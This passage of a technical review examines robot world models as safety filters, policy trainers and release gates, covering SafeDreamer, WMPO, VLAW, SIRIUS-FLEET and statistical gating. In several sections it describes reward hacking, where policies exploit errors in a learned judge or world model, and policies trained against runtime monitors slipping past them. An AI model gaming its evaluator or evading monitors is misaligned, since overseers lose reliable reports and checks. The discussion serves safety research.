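Cao and Bansal first compared the three signals on a simulated car. They trained the world model on 1,500 runs at normal speed, then added a slippery zone where the car went 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was about the same inside the zone as outside it, and stayed below its threshold. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps because its revised safety values were no lower than the original ones. The car hit an obstacle with either method. The latent prediction error rose sharply in the zone, and the filter that used it steered the car away in time.

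This case shows that both of the other signals can miss a change in the physics, though the case was designed to expose that weakness. ACoFi did better than a fixed threshold in its own paper's car tests, where the speed and steering varied randomly.

The second test used a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures, and its success rate was comparable to the other methods'. They then created mismatches by changing the length of the world model's time step or delaying its camera images. With these mismatches, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures.

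UNISafe avoided failures but left many tasks unfinished, because it often classified the arm's situation as out-of-distribution and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter also left more tasks unfinished when the model was wrong, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. An unfinished lift is usually better than a broken jar, so a stockroom that handles dangerous chemicals might reasonably prefer UNISafe, but a stockroom that handles harmless goods might not want to keep sending someone to restart the arm.

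In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The team replayed recorded actions, half from successful throws and half from failures, under three conditions. They ran 20 replays of each kind per condition with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs.

All the filters prevented many failures under normal conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but the basic filter and ACoFi prevented few. When camera images were delayed by 10 steps (about two thirds of a second), Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best filter.

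Twenty replays are too few to measure a rate precisely. If a filter prevents half of the failures, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way. The replayed actions also don't respond to the filter's interventions, so UNISafe could not stall the arm as it did in simulation. The hardware results therefore don't show which filter would work best with a policy that reacts to those interventions.

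Searching for the worst nearby state takes extra time. Cao and Bansal's filter averaged 39.59 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, compared with 17 to 18 milliseconds for the others. That fits within the 67 milliseconds available at 15 steps a second, but a smaller computer on the robot might be too slow.

### What prediction error can miss

Like the simpler error monitors, this filter reacts only after an error appears, so a jar has to slip before the radius can grow. The radius starts at its maximum, which gives some protection, but it may have shrunk by the time the arm lifts. The filter could carry its recent errors over from one jar to the next, as Huriot and colleagues suggest for related tasks, so that it starts the second lift more cautiously than the first.

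The maximum radius can also be too small. Its guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's rescue actions may take the arm into situations that those runs don't contain. Even if every new error exceeds the maximum, adaptive conformal inference can't expand the radius beyond it.

Some errors don't cause a mismatch between the predicted and inferred states. If the latent state doesn't represent how hard the gripper presses on the glass, the two states can match while the force exceeds 12 newtons. The encoder also uses the world model's prediction when it infers the current state, so the inferred state is not fully independent of the prediction. A force sensor would provide a separate check.

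A large prediction error doesn't show whether the world model or the camera data is at fault. In the tomato test, delayed images raised the error even though the tomato behaved normally. Caution is sensible in both cases, but retraining the world model on delayed images could teach it false physics. Engineers need to check the cameras and their timing before they use the logged errors as training data.

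A safety filter could use both ensemble disagreement and prediction error, since disagreement can flag an unfamiliar action before the robot takes it and prediction error can reveal a change in a familiar one. Cao and Bansal compared the two signals but did not test a filter that combines them. Such a filter might catch more hazards, but it could also stop the robot more often. Engineers would have to measure both effects with the policy they intend to release.

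## Can one model both train a policy and judge it?

The stockroom's engineers could use one world model to train the policy, test each updated version before release, and monitor the arm by comparing the model's predictions with the camera images. When a jar slipped, they would fine-tune the model on the logged lift, and all three uses would benefit. Recordings of failures are scarce, and dividing them among several models would leave each with fewer.

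Developers are moving towards using one model for both. According to Hou and colleagues, robot world models were first used to check or rank candidate actions and have become environments for training policies, and some systems now update the policy and the world model together. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* raises the main objection, that a model used to train a policy can't certify it alone, because training optimises the policy against the same errors the test has to find.

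### Ten candidates and one bad grip

Suppose the engineers score ten candidate policies with world model A. Nine of them grip the jar around its body. Candidate 7 hooks it by the rim, which works on empty jars but often fails on full ones, and model A's data contain rim grips on empty jars only. Model B learned from another stockroom, where arms had tried rim grips on full jars. The figures are invented and give the share of lifts without a drop:

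| Candidate | Grip | Model A | Model B | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Body | 87% | 89% | 88% |
| 7 | Rim | 96% | 58% | 55% |
| 8 | Body | 86% | 83% | 85% |
| The other seven | Body | 77–84% | 77–86% | 76–84% |

On the nine ordinary candidates, model A is off by an average of 1.2 percentage points and model B by 1.6. But engineers who release the candidate with model A's highest score will choose candidate 7, the worst of the ten. Picking at random would have given them only a one-in-ten chance of choosing it. Another 10,000 lifts in model A would only make the 96% more precise. Model B is slightly less accurate on the other candidates, but it exposes the fault because its errors differ from model A's. A second model trained on model A's data would probably have repeated the error.

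Training makes the problem worse. Choosing among ten finished policies can only be affected by a scoring error that one of them happens to trigger, whereas training changes the policy in whatever direction raises its score. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for scoring robot behaviour, makes the same distinction. Developers who only use a score to rank policies produced without it need average accuracy and calibration. If they train the policy on the score, a single region where the score is wrong can ruin the policy.

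Model A could still serve as a monitor, because the camera supplies independent evidence that a simulated test lacks. But it would detect the problem only once the jar is slipping. A safety filter that relies on model A's predictions would allow the rim grip.

### Training with a limit on harm

One way to make imagined training safer is to give the policy a limit on harm as well as a reward. *SafeDreamer* (2023) does this with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises when the policy breaks the limit. In the basic form of the method, the policy maximises

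$$J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-b\big)$$

where $J_R$ is the expected reward, $J_C$ is the expected safety cost and $b$ is the highest cost allowed. After each round, the multiplier changes according to

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-b)\}$$

where $\eta$ is a step size.

SafeDreamer starts with data from a random policy and then repeats these steps:

1. It updates the world model on recorded sequences and converts them into latent states.
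2. It runs the policy inside the world model from those states.
3. It updates two critics, networks that estimate future reward and future safety cost.
4. It updates the policy and the multiplier.
5. It runs the policy in the actual environment for one episode, adds up the safety cost, and stores the results as new data.

Suppose a fast lift earns a reward of 10 and drops 5% of jars, while a gentle lift earns 8 and drops 0.5%. The drop limit is 1%, the multiplier starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1. The policy first chooses the fast lift, so the multiplier rises by 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4. Each lift's score is its reward minus the multiplier times its drop percentage, so the fast lift now scores 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 8.0 and the gentle lift scores 7.8. The policy chooses the fast lift again, which raises the multiplier to 0.8. The scores are then 6.0 and 7.6, so the policy switches to the gentle lift.

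The method fails if the world model wrongly predicts how often jars are dropped. If it predicts that fast lifts drop only 0.8% of jars, they meet the limit in simulation and training does not steer the policy away from them. If it predicts 0.3%, fast lifts appear safer than gentle ones, and a higher multiplier would push the policy further towards them. A release test in the same world model would repeat the wrong figure and pass the policy.

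SafeDreamer's fifth step can correct this because it records costs from the environment, not from the model. On a real arm, though, the correction would require dropping jars, so the engineers would want to run that step over a padded tray.

### Tuning a robot policy inside a video model

Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *WMPO*, trained a robot policy entirely inside a video world model. They began with a policy that had learned by imitating people. Their procedure has five steps:

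1. The robot attempts the task, for example 128 times, with the starting policy.
2. The researchers fine-tune the world model on these attempts so that it can simulate failures.
3. They train a second network, the judge, to tell success from failure in the same attempts.
4. The policy runs several times in the world model from one real starting scene, and the judge marks each rollout 1 or 0.
5. Training makes the actions in successful rollouts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

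The strength of each push depends on how a rollout's mark $R_i$ compares with the others in its group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

In a group of eight rollouts with four successes, each success gets a weight of 1 in the policy update. If all eight fail, the method discards the group because it has nothing to compare. But if the judge mistakenly accepts one of those eight failures, the method keeps the group and gives the false success a weight of about 2.6. On a hard task, where true successes are rare, a judge's occasional mistakes can therefore have a large influence on the policy.

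The judge's F1 score, which penalizes both false successes and missed successes, was above 0.95 out of 1 on every simulated task. Zhu and colleagues say this effectively mitigates reward hacking, in which a policy learns to satisfy the judge without doing the task. An accuracy score can't establish that by itself, because training can steer the policy towards the few rollouts the judge gets wrong. A judge's accuracy on real video also may not carry over to generated video. Wan and colleagues cite an eight-point gap between the two for the judge in GE-Sim 2.0, whose developers attribute the gap to flaws in the generated images.

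Two design choices also matter for safety. The judge scores short clips and accepts a whole rollout if any clip looks successful, so an arm that put a jar on the shelf and then knocked it off could pass. The researchers also removed the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, though they still limited each update. Removing it encourages new behaviour, which may include new ways to exploit the model. Safe policy improvement, by contrast, accepts a change only if it does not reduce performance under any plausible model.

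The freedom also produced a useful behavior that nobody had demonstrated. In a simulated insertion task, the starting policy kept pushing a misaligned part against the peg until time ran out. The trained policy lifted the part, realigned it and inserted it.

A similar task on a real robot left only 5 millimetres of clearance. The starting policy succeeded in 53% of 30 trials, compared with 60% for a policy trained directly on the same 128 attempts and 70% for the policy trained in the world model. These trials were independent of the world model and the judge, but the difference between the starting policy's 16 successes and the world-model policy's 21 could easily be due to chance.

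The simulated experiments are stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues used a physics simulator in place of the real world and tested each policy from 128 starting states on each of four tasks. Average success rose from 33.6% to 47.1% with 128 attempts per task, and to 57.6% with 1,280. The best competing method reached 37.3% and 42.4%, respectively. So the policy learned skills that worked outside the model that trained it.

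*World-Env* (2025) also trains a policy in a simulated world, with a vision-language model as the judge. It uses geometry to calculate the robot's next position from the command, and uses the learned simulator only to generate the next image. This leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit, although the errors about jars remain.

### Improving the policy and the world model in turn

A policy trained in a fixed world model gradually moves away from the behaviour the model learned from. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by returning to the real robot between rounds of training. Their Franka arm stacked blocks, opened books, wiped marks off a whiteboard, scooped snacks into a bowl and drew circles.

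In each of two rounds, the arm made 50 real attempts at each kind of task and people recorded the outcomes. The researchers fine-tuned the world model on all the attempts so far, mixed with its original training data to prevent overfitting. The policy then made 500 imagined attempts per task, and a vision-language judge selected the successes. Finally, the researchers trained the policy on both the real and imagined successes.

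The researchers had fine-tuned the judge on first-round attempts. On 40 attempts that people had also marked, it accepted 8 of the 18 failures when asked for a plain yes or no. The researchers accepted an imagined attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 80%, which greatly reduced the false successes.

The real attempts also improved the world model. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 real clips, 20 of which showed a failure, in two versions of the model. The version trained only on demonstrations wrongly predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures, while the version trained on the policy's own attempts made that mistake once. The test doesn't show how this error rate changed as the policy learned. Wan and colleagues recommend measuring a judge's error on runs from both the first and last versions of a policy, which would also be useful for a world model.

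Average success on the real arm rose from 46.0% to 74.4% after one round and 86.8% after two. (The abstract gives a gain of 39.2 points, but the detailed results give 40.8.) Training on the real successes alone raised success to 75.2%, so the imagined attempts added 11.6 points. With 50 trials on each of five tasks, that difference is too large to be explained by chance variation among the trials.

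This is good evidence that a policy can learn from a world model despite the model's errors. Guo and colleagues measured success on the arm itself, so errors in the world model or the judge couldn't inflate the result. They didn't test whether the world model could have replaced the trials on the arm.

They also measured task success, not safety. A scooping attempt counted as a success if most of the snacks ended up in the bowl, even if the arm spilled some. Wan and colleagues report that, across benchmarks that score safety separately, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

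Updating the policy and the world model together makes a higher simulated score hard to interpret. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* points out that a policy may appear to improve because the updated model has a new bias, and a model may appear to improve because the policy has learned to avoid situations the model predicts badly. Engineers can partly separate these effects by running the old policy in the new model. Suppose the old policy scored 70% in the old model, and the new policy scores 85% in the new model. If the old policy scores 83% in the new model, most of the 15-point rise comes from the change of model. Engineers then need real trials to find out which model is more accurate.

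### A world model that watches while people teach

*Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presented SIRIUS-FLEET, an earlier system that avoided much of this problem by keeping its world model out of policy training. The world model monitors the robot for trouble, and people correct the robot.

The world model predicts several possible futures as the robot works. One detector estimates whether they lead to failure, and another checks whether they look unfamiliar. If either raises an alarm, a person watches and takes over if necessary. The policy then trains on the recorded runs, including the person's corrections. The failure detector also retrains, with the moments just before each takeover labelled as failures, but the world model stays frozen.

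The system also relaxes its test for unfamiliar situations as the robot improves. It flags a situation that is further from known situations than $\theta$% of recorded ones, where

$$\theta = 95.2-17.7\,e^{-3.2u}$$

and $u$ is the share of the time the robot works without human control. (The printed formula uses the share under human control, but the paper's graph and explanation imply this version.) The threshold is 77.5% for a robot that always needs help and about 94.5% for one that never does.

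Liu and colleagues tested the system on ten real tasks with a Franka arm:

| Round | Policy alone | With monitor and human help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | Full human supervision |
| 2 | 52.5% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 71.5% | 96.3% |

Human involvement also fell, from about 37% of the time in the second round to 24% in the third, judging by the published measure of human effort. The researchers measured the "policy alone" results without the monitor, so those results don't depend on the world model's assessment of the policy.

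The adjustable threshold could make a monitor that misses failures miss even more. After the first round, people step in only when the monitor raises an alarm. If it misses failures, it will raise fewer alarms, the robot will appear more independent, and the threshold will loosen further. The high success rates suggest that this didn't happen in the test, but a company running such a system should have people check some runs that raised no alarm. The experiment involved only five operators and slow tasks in which people could easily correct mistakes.

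Later systems have extended both parts of this loop. RECAP trains a policy on demonstrations, its own attempts and human corrections. According to Wan and colleagues, it more than doubled the rate of work on the hardest household tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. VLAW and similar systems use the world model in training. CheckVLA instead uses a separately trained, frozen world model to check each planned chunk of actions.

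### Ways to make the judge independent

Researchers have used held-back real trials more than any other remedy, and the results from WMPO, VLAW and SIRIUS-FLEET all depend on them. These trials measure the policy directly, so they can reveal a fault that the world model and the judge share. But they are slow, and they lose some of their independence when engineers use them to choose among candidates. If 20 candidates each succeed 80% of the time and each gets 50 trials, the best will score about 90% by luck alone. That candidate therefore needs fresh trials before release.

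Training the judge on separate data would have exposed candidate 7. The engineers should divide the recordings by robot, site or period, because neighbouring images from one lift are nearly identical and the two sets would not be separate if both contained them. Dividing the recordings leaves each model with fewer failures to learn from, and both sets can still lack the same cases. If no arm in either stockroom has used the new gripper pads, both models will predict that the jar stays put.

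A different architecture helps with errors caused by the design, such as a video model's inability to represent force, but it can't supply missing data. A conventional calculation may be more useful here than a second neural network. For example, if someone has measured the friction of the new pads, the friction formula will rule out a squeeze of 6 newtons however convincing the video looks. CheckVLA shows that a working system can include a separate checker, but it doesn't show how many more faults a separate design finds in a release test.

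The strictest remedy is a judge that the training process never queries. Wan and colleagues propose a panel of such judges and a simple measure of how much of an improvement is real:

$$\text{share confirmed}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in score from the first version of the policy to the last. If the training judge's success rate rises from 60% to 95% while the panel's rises from 58% to 65%, the panel's 7-point gain is 20% of the training judge's 35-point gain. A negative ratio would mean that the policy got worse by the panel's scores. The ratio is unreliable when the training judge's score changes little, so developers should publish both differences.

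Nobody has yet run this test on a learned judge for robots, according to Wan and colleagues, although the necessary simulators and training programs are public. The evidence comes from language models, where a weak judge's scores can show gains that an independent panel doesn't confirm, and the gap widens as training continues. Robot policies probably behave similarly, since training optimizes the score in both cases, but the size of the effect is unknown.

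Runtime monitors have the same problem. Wan and colleagues point out that training a policy against a monitor weakens the guarantee behind a conformal alarm threshold, because the policy then produces runs unlike those used to set the threshold. Some of the new runs may be dangerous without setting off the monitor.

Even a judge outside the training program can become part of training if engineers keep retraining a rejected policy until it passes, because the judge then selects the final policy. If each dangerous candidate has a 5% chance of passing by mistake, the chance that at least one passes in 20 independent attempts is 64%. The engineers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts and replacing some of the hidden tests each time.

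*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recommends testing the whole loop over several cycles, using a set of failures and physical conditions hidden from the world model. In the stockroom, this would mean keeping some cases of dropped jars out of training, even though the arm could learn from them. The engineers could still use the shared model to train the arm and search for faults, since a simulated accident is worth checking on the real arm whichever model produced it. When a hidden test exposes a fault, they could move that case into the training data and replace it in the test set with a new one.

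## How fast can a changed policy be retested, and what does a pass show?

Some learned simulators now generate video in real time, so engineers can finish the simulated part of a retest in minutes or hours. How much a pass shows depends on the number of runs, the accuracy of the simulator and how many earlier candidate policies went through the same test.

### A simulator that keeps up with the robot

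Many video models are slow because they remove the noise from each frame in many small steps. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) avoid most of those steps by using consistency models. To train one, they add the same noise to an image at two strengths and teach a network to turn the noisier version into the cleaner one. The network learns to remove a lot of noise at once, so it needs only a few steps per image.

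They train the simulator in two stages. An encoder learns to compress camera images into latent states, and a decoder learns to turn these back into images. They then freeze both and train another consistency model to predict the next latent state from the recent ones and the robot's actions. During training they add a little noise to the recent states, because the finished model must work from its own imperfect predictions. In a rollout, the simulator discards the oldest states, so later frames take no longer to predict than earlier ones.

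The simulator produces 15 frames a second on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics processor (GPU). The recordings contain 10 frames for each second of motion, so the simulator runs about one and a half times as fast as the robot. Its video stays stable for more than ten minutes, but the frames are small, at 128 by 128 pixels.

To compare the simulator with reality, the team tested finished and partly trained versions of four kinds of policy on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile of pieces into a tray. Each policy started from the same 20 arrangements per task in the simulator and on a real two-armed robot. The correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across the tasks. Scores tended to be slightly higher in the simulator on every task except pushing the block.

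Wang, Syed and colleagues conclude that a policy that does much better than another in the simulator will probably do better on the robot too. That is a good reason to use the simulator to choose candidate policies. But the 20 arrangements came from the simulator's training distribution, so the comparison doesn't cover new objects or new gripper pads. The scores also measured task progress, not unsafe events.

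In Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026), the lead author, Yixuan Wang, writes that the simulator can show a mug slipping out of the gripper or a rope swinging past a clip, and that it has no bias towards hits or misses. This would be an advantage over simulators that turn missed grasps into successes. The training data may explain the lack of bias, because people recorded unscripted play, which probably contains many failures. Wang doesn't say how often the simulator gets such outcomes wrong.

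The speed applies only to the rollouts. After a change of gripper pads, the stockroom's engineers also have to update the simulator. In the paper, one person needed about six hours to record the 600 episodes for each task, and training took about 18 hours on an H200, a data-centre GPU. Fine-tuning an existing model should be quicker, but the paper gives no time for it. Simulated results might therefore be ready within an hour for a new policy in an unchanged stockroom, but could take a day after a change of pads.

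### How many clean runs a limit needs

Suppose a candidate completes $n$ independent rollouts without an unsafe event. If its unsafe rate in the simulator is $p$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 300 clean rollouts the bound is about 1%. The table gives the cost for rollouts of 8 seconds at real-time speed, leaving out the policy's own computation and the scoring:

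| Limit on the simulated unsafe rate | Clean rollouts | Time on one GPU | Time on 40 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 40 minutes | 1 minute |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 67 hours | 1.7 hours |

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller measure of computing time, which includes the time the policies took to choose their actions. Its 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds took 100 GPU-hours on H100s, another data-centre GPU. That is 86 GPU-seconds per rollout, or 2.9 for each simulated second. At that rate, 300 rollouts of 8 seconds take 1.9 GPU-hours instead of 40 minutes, and 30,000 take about 190 GPU-hours. Scoring the videos with a vision-language model would add to this. RoboWorld appears to be the WorldArena system under another name, since both have identical correlations with the RoboArena leaderboard, so it doesn't count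 as further confirmation.

The rollouts also have to be independent. If the engineers run 10 rollouts from each of 30 starting images, and the outcome depends mostly on the image, they have done little more than 30 tests. Thirty tests without a failure give an upper bound of nearly 10% on the failure rate.

A test that allows no unsafe events will reject many acceptable policies. A candidate with a simulated unsafe rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 clean rollouts. Allowing one unsafe event requires 473 rollouts for the same bound, and the engineers have to choose this rule before testing. If they instead plan 299 rollouts, the fewest that give a 1% bound, and run 174 more whenever exactly one is unsafe, a candidate with an unsafe rate of exactly 1% passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because the extra rollouts give it a second chance to pass.

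Sequential tests let engineers look at the results as they arrive without raising the error rate in this way. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one for comparing two policies. The evaluator first fixes the false-positive rate and the largest number of trials. After each pair of trials, the evaluator uses a precomputed rule to decide whether to continue, stop without having shown a difference, or declare one policy better. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this approach to scores with more than two values, such as partial credit. Stopping early matters most on real robots because every trial takes someone's time.

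A gate that compares success rates, like Robo-COP's, needs a two-sided confidence interval, which the Clopper–Pearson method calculates directly from the binomial distribution. In an example from NVIDIA, a policy that succeeds in 90% of 70 runs has a 95% interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 runs, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%. After 70 runs of each policy, engineers could easily mistake a candidate 5 points worse than the current policy for an equal one.

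### What the bound says about the real arm

The 1% bound describes the policy's behaviour in the simulator. Suppose that the simulator shows a share $s$ of the unsafe events that would happen on the real arm. Its false alarms can only raise the simulated rate, so

$$p_{\text{real}}\le \frac{p_{\text{sim}}}{s}$$

If the simulator shows a share $s$ = 60% of unsafe events, a simulated bound of $p_{\text{sim}}$ = 1% becomes a real bound of 1.7%. If $s$ is 10%, the real bound is 10%. If the simulator shows none of the unsafe events, as when engineers use a video model to check a force limit, even a million clean rollouts give no real bound. Extra GPUs reduce $p_{\text{sim}}$ but don't change $s$, which engineers can estimate only from unsafe events on real hardware, including ones they stage with props.

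Broken rollouts are another difficulty. RoboWorld's scorer checks the wrist camera's view for simulation errors and judges progress from the two fixed cameras, so it can give a policy partial credit for what it achieved before an error, such as an object vanishing. This is a fair way to rank policies, but in a safety test, a video that breaks down after five seconds provides no evidence about the remaining three. If 30 of 300 rollouts break down and the engineers count them as possibly unsafe, the bound rises from 1% to about 13%. Discarding them would lower the bound, but a simulator may well break down most often during complicated contact, when the arm is most likely to do damage.

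### Why later updates need a stricter test

A 95% bound accepts a 5% risk of passing a policy that exceeds the limit. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, show how this risk accumulates. If each of $G$ unacceptable versions independently has a probability $\eta$ of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-\eta)^G$$

With $\eta = 5\%$, the 64% risk over 20 attempts grows to 93% over a year of weekly updates. These figures assume every candidate is unsafe. If only one in ten is unsafe, the risk over a year is still about 23%.

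Sun and colleagues developed their remedy, continual validation, for AI systems that analyse data, but the statistics carry over to robots. The engineers freeze each proposed version before they test it, and run the test on newly simulated cases. They also set a limit $\delta$ on the chance of ever releasing an unacceptable version, and divide it among all future updates. In a simplified form, update number $r$ gets

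$$\delta_r=\frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 r^2}$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ however many updates follow, because the sum of $1/r^2$ over all whole numbers is $\pi^2/6$. If the stockroom sets $\delta = 5\%$ and wants to show a simulated unsafe rate below 1%, it needs:

| Update | Allowed chance of a false pass | Clean rollouts needed | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 348 | 46 minutes |
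| 10th | 0.030% | 806 | 1.8 hours |
| 52nd | 0.0011% | 1,134 | 2.5 hours |

The test for the 52nd update is thousands of times stricter than an ordinary 5% test, but it takes fewer than four times as many rollouts, so a company that can run simulated gates can also run this stricter test. Rejected candidates have to count as updates too, or engineers could keep retrying without the test getting stricter.

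The engineers may want separate limits for dry jars, wet jars and crowded crates. If a candidate must pass in every condition, they don't have to divide the error budget among the conditions, because an unsafe candidate exceeds the limit in at least one of them and has at most a $\delta_r$ chance of passing there. But each condition needs a full set of rollouts, so testing ten conditions takes ten times as long as testing one.

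In computer experiments on drug studies and product launches, a language model proposed ten updates to a data-analysis system with a target false-claim rate of at most 5%. Without continual validation, the rate reached 9.8% in the drug studies and 18.3% in the product launches. With it, the rate never exceeded 4.5%, and the systems kept 82% and 96%, respectively, of the statistical power that the best valid updates could have given.

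Sun and colleagues require new cases each time because developers can overfit a fixed test. In their extreme example, a version behaves correctly on every stored case and wrongly on everything else. A robot policy is unlikely to overfit this completely, but retraining after every failed test pushes it in that direction. Real recordings are harder to replace than simulated cases, so developers may have to reuse them. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes how to limit the chance of approving any unacceptable change when test data are reused, even if the developer adapts each proposal to earlier approvals.

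However, new cases can't correct a simulator that always shows a rim grip holding. The lifetime guarantee covers only the simulated conditions, so policies could use the rim grip more and more while every release still met the guarantee.

A gate can also let a robot get worse gradually. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) studies this problem, called bio-creep, and compares rules that test each update against the current version with rules that test it against the first approved version. If each update may be up to 1 percentage point worse than the current version, 20 updates can lower performance by 20 points without any of them failing. Testing against the first approved version prevents that, but it lets an update undo improvements made after that version. Robo-COP compares a candidate's success with the recent success rate,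 so it could allow the same slow decline. For a safety property, applying one fixed limit to every version avoids the problem.

### Which evidence survives a change

After an update, the engineers have to decide which old test results they can still use. Wang and colleagues, in their survey of world-model safety, call this assurance renewal and keep it separate from monitoring, which detects a mismatch, and adaptation, which changes the model or policy. A successful adaptation doesn't show that the robot is still safe. They point out that a new encoder can invalidate the calibration of latent states, a new predictor can invalidate a filter's safety margins, and new sensors or software can invalidate limits on timing. For the stockroom, this reasoning suggests the following:

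| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence the engineers can usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Simulated tests, real trials and monitor thresholds | Checks of the simulator, if the new policy's actions stay within its operating envelope |
| World model | Checks of the simulator, all tests run in it, and the margins of any filter that uses it | Real trials of the policy, if the arm doesn't use the world model while it works |
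| Cameras | Policy tests, latent-state calibration, monitor thresholds and timing | Friction measurements and tests of the mechanical force limit |
| Scoring rule | Every verdict that used it | Saved rollouts, which the new rule can score again |

A new world model is an expensive change by this reckoning, because it affects both the tests and any monitor or filter that relies on it. The survey suggests a way to find out where the change matters. The engineers give the old model $M$ and the new model $M'$ the same situations and candidate plans, and record the safety-relevant decisions $G$ that follow from each, such as which plans are acceptable and which is safest. A decision-critical error is then

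$$\text{DCE}(M,M')=\mathbf{1}\big[\,G(M)\neq G(M')\,\big]$$

which is 1 if any decision changes and 0 otherwise. After the engineers update the simulator for the new pads, a squeeze of 6 newtons should change from acceptable to unacceptable. If a firm, slow lift that used to pass now fails as well, they need a real lift to find out which model is right. When no decision changes, the two models may still share an error.

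Wang and colleagues also recommend testing every update on a frozen set of scenarios, which shows whether an old fault has returned. A failure on this set is a good reason to reject the update. Once developers have tuned earlier versions against the set, however, a pass can't support a bound on the unsafe rate, so engineers need new rollouts for that.

The survey found little direct evidence on automatically recertifying systems that keep updating their world models. Its recommendations are sensible engineering practice, but no experiment has shown how many dangerous updates they would stop.

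### Fixing the rules before the results arrive

*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the more careful update procedures for a working robot. Its system, KnowBody, lets a vision-language model control an arm without retraining. The system instead revises a partial model of the robot's body, which records how the arm's movements shift the camera image and where the fingertips are. This body model predicts much less than a world model does, but a bad revision could mislead the robot in a similar way.

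The system proposes a revision from one set of recordings and tests it on later ones:

1. It freezes the old and new body models, the acceptance criteria and the list of future attempts that will count.
2. It compares both models on the same movements.
3. It checks that the new model is better in the new conditions and still accurate in the old ones.
4. It releases the new model only between episodes, so that the robot never changes models halfway through a task.

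Under Lou and colleagues' rule, a registered attempt still counts toward the total if the robot rejects or interrupts it, or if the cameras miss its result. Suppose the stockroom registers 20 real lifts, of which 15 succeed, one fails and four are interrupted by someone. Leaving out the interrupted lifts gives a success rate of 94%, and replacing them with later successes gives 95%. Under the rule, the rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%. A release gate should use this rule because people tend to interrupt lifts that are going wrong. Several attempts within one episode also don't count as independent evidence.

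KnowBody keeps track of which lessons depend on which measurements. For example, the robot might learn that a grasp works when its fingertips stop less than 10 millimetres from an object. If a new measurement then moves the estimated fingertip position by 4 millimetres, the recorded images and outcomes stay the same, but a gap the system had calculated as 8 millimetres may really have been 12. The system recalculates the old gaps, adjusts the rule, and doesn't use it until it passes a new test. Lessons that don't depend on the fingertip position remain in use. Learning can't change the fixed limits on the arm's motion.

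In 16 trials on four real tasks, KnowBody completed 12, while the same vision-language model without it completed 4. Learning between trials was off, so this result doesn't test the update procedure. With learning on, the model needed 29 to 53% fewer decisions for its fifth success on each task than for its first. The results don't include how many bad revisions the checks caught, and no experiment measured safety.

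### Staged release and rollback

A candidate that passes its simulated tests still needs testing in the stockroom. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with a shadow or canary release. In a shadow release, the candidate receives the live camera images and chooses actions, but the current policy controls the arm. The engineers can see where the two policies disagree without risking a jar, but they can't observe the results of the candidate's actions, so they learn little about contact. In a canary release, the candidate controls a small part of the real work, such as one arm out of ten or only the plastic jars.

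To show with 95% confidence that the candidate drops fewer than one jar in a thousand, the engineers need about 3,000 real lifts without a drop. An arm that makes 400 lifts a day would take seven and a half days, so a weekly update would replace the candidate before its trial ended. Ten similar arms could finish in less than a day, but all ten would be running the untested version. A company with one arm would have to update it less often or settle for a weaker claim.

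If the canary release goes badly, the options given in the survey are to stop learning, return to an earlier version, narrow the conditions in which the robot works, or ask a person to review the case. The engineers should decide beforehand which signal triggers which response. They also need records of the policy, world model, sensor settings and reason for each intervention. For example, when a safety filter makes the arm set a jar back down, the log must record that the filter intervened. Otherwise the next round of training may treat the correction as part of an ordinary lift, and the policy won't learn that its own action was unsafe.

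A rollback has to restore versions that work together. An old policy running under a monitor tuned for the new one may set off false alarms or fail without an alarm. Restoring one component may also leave errors in another. If the world model learned false physics from delayed camera images, engineers can reload an earlier world model, but any policy trained in the faulty one keeps what it learned. Engineers can use version records to find those policies.

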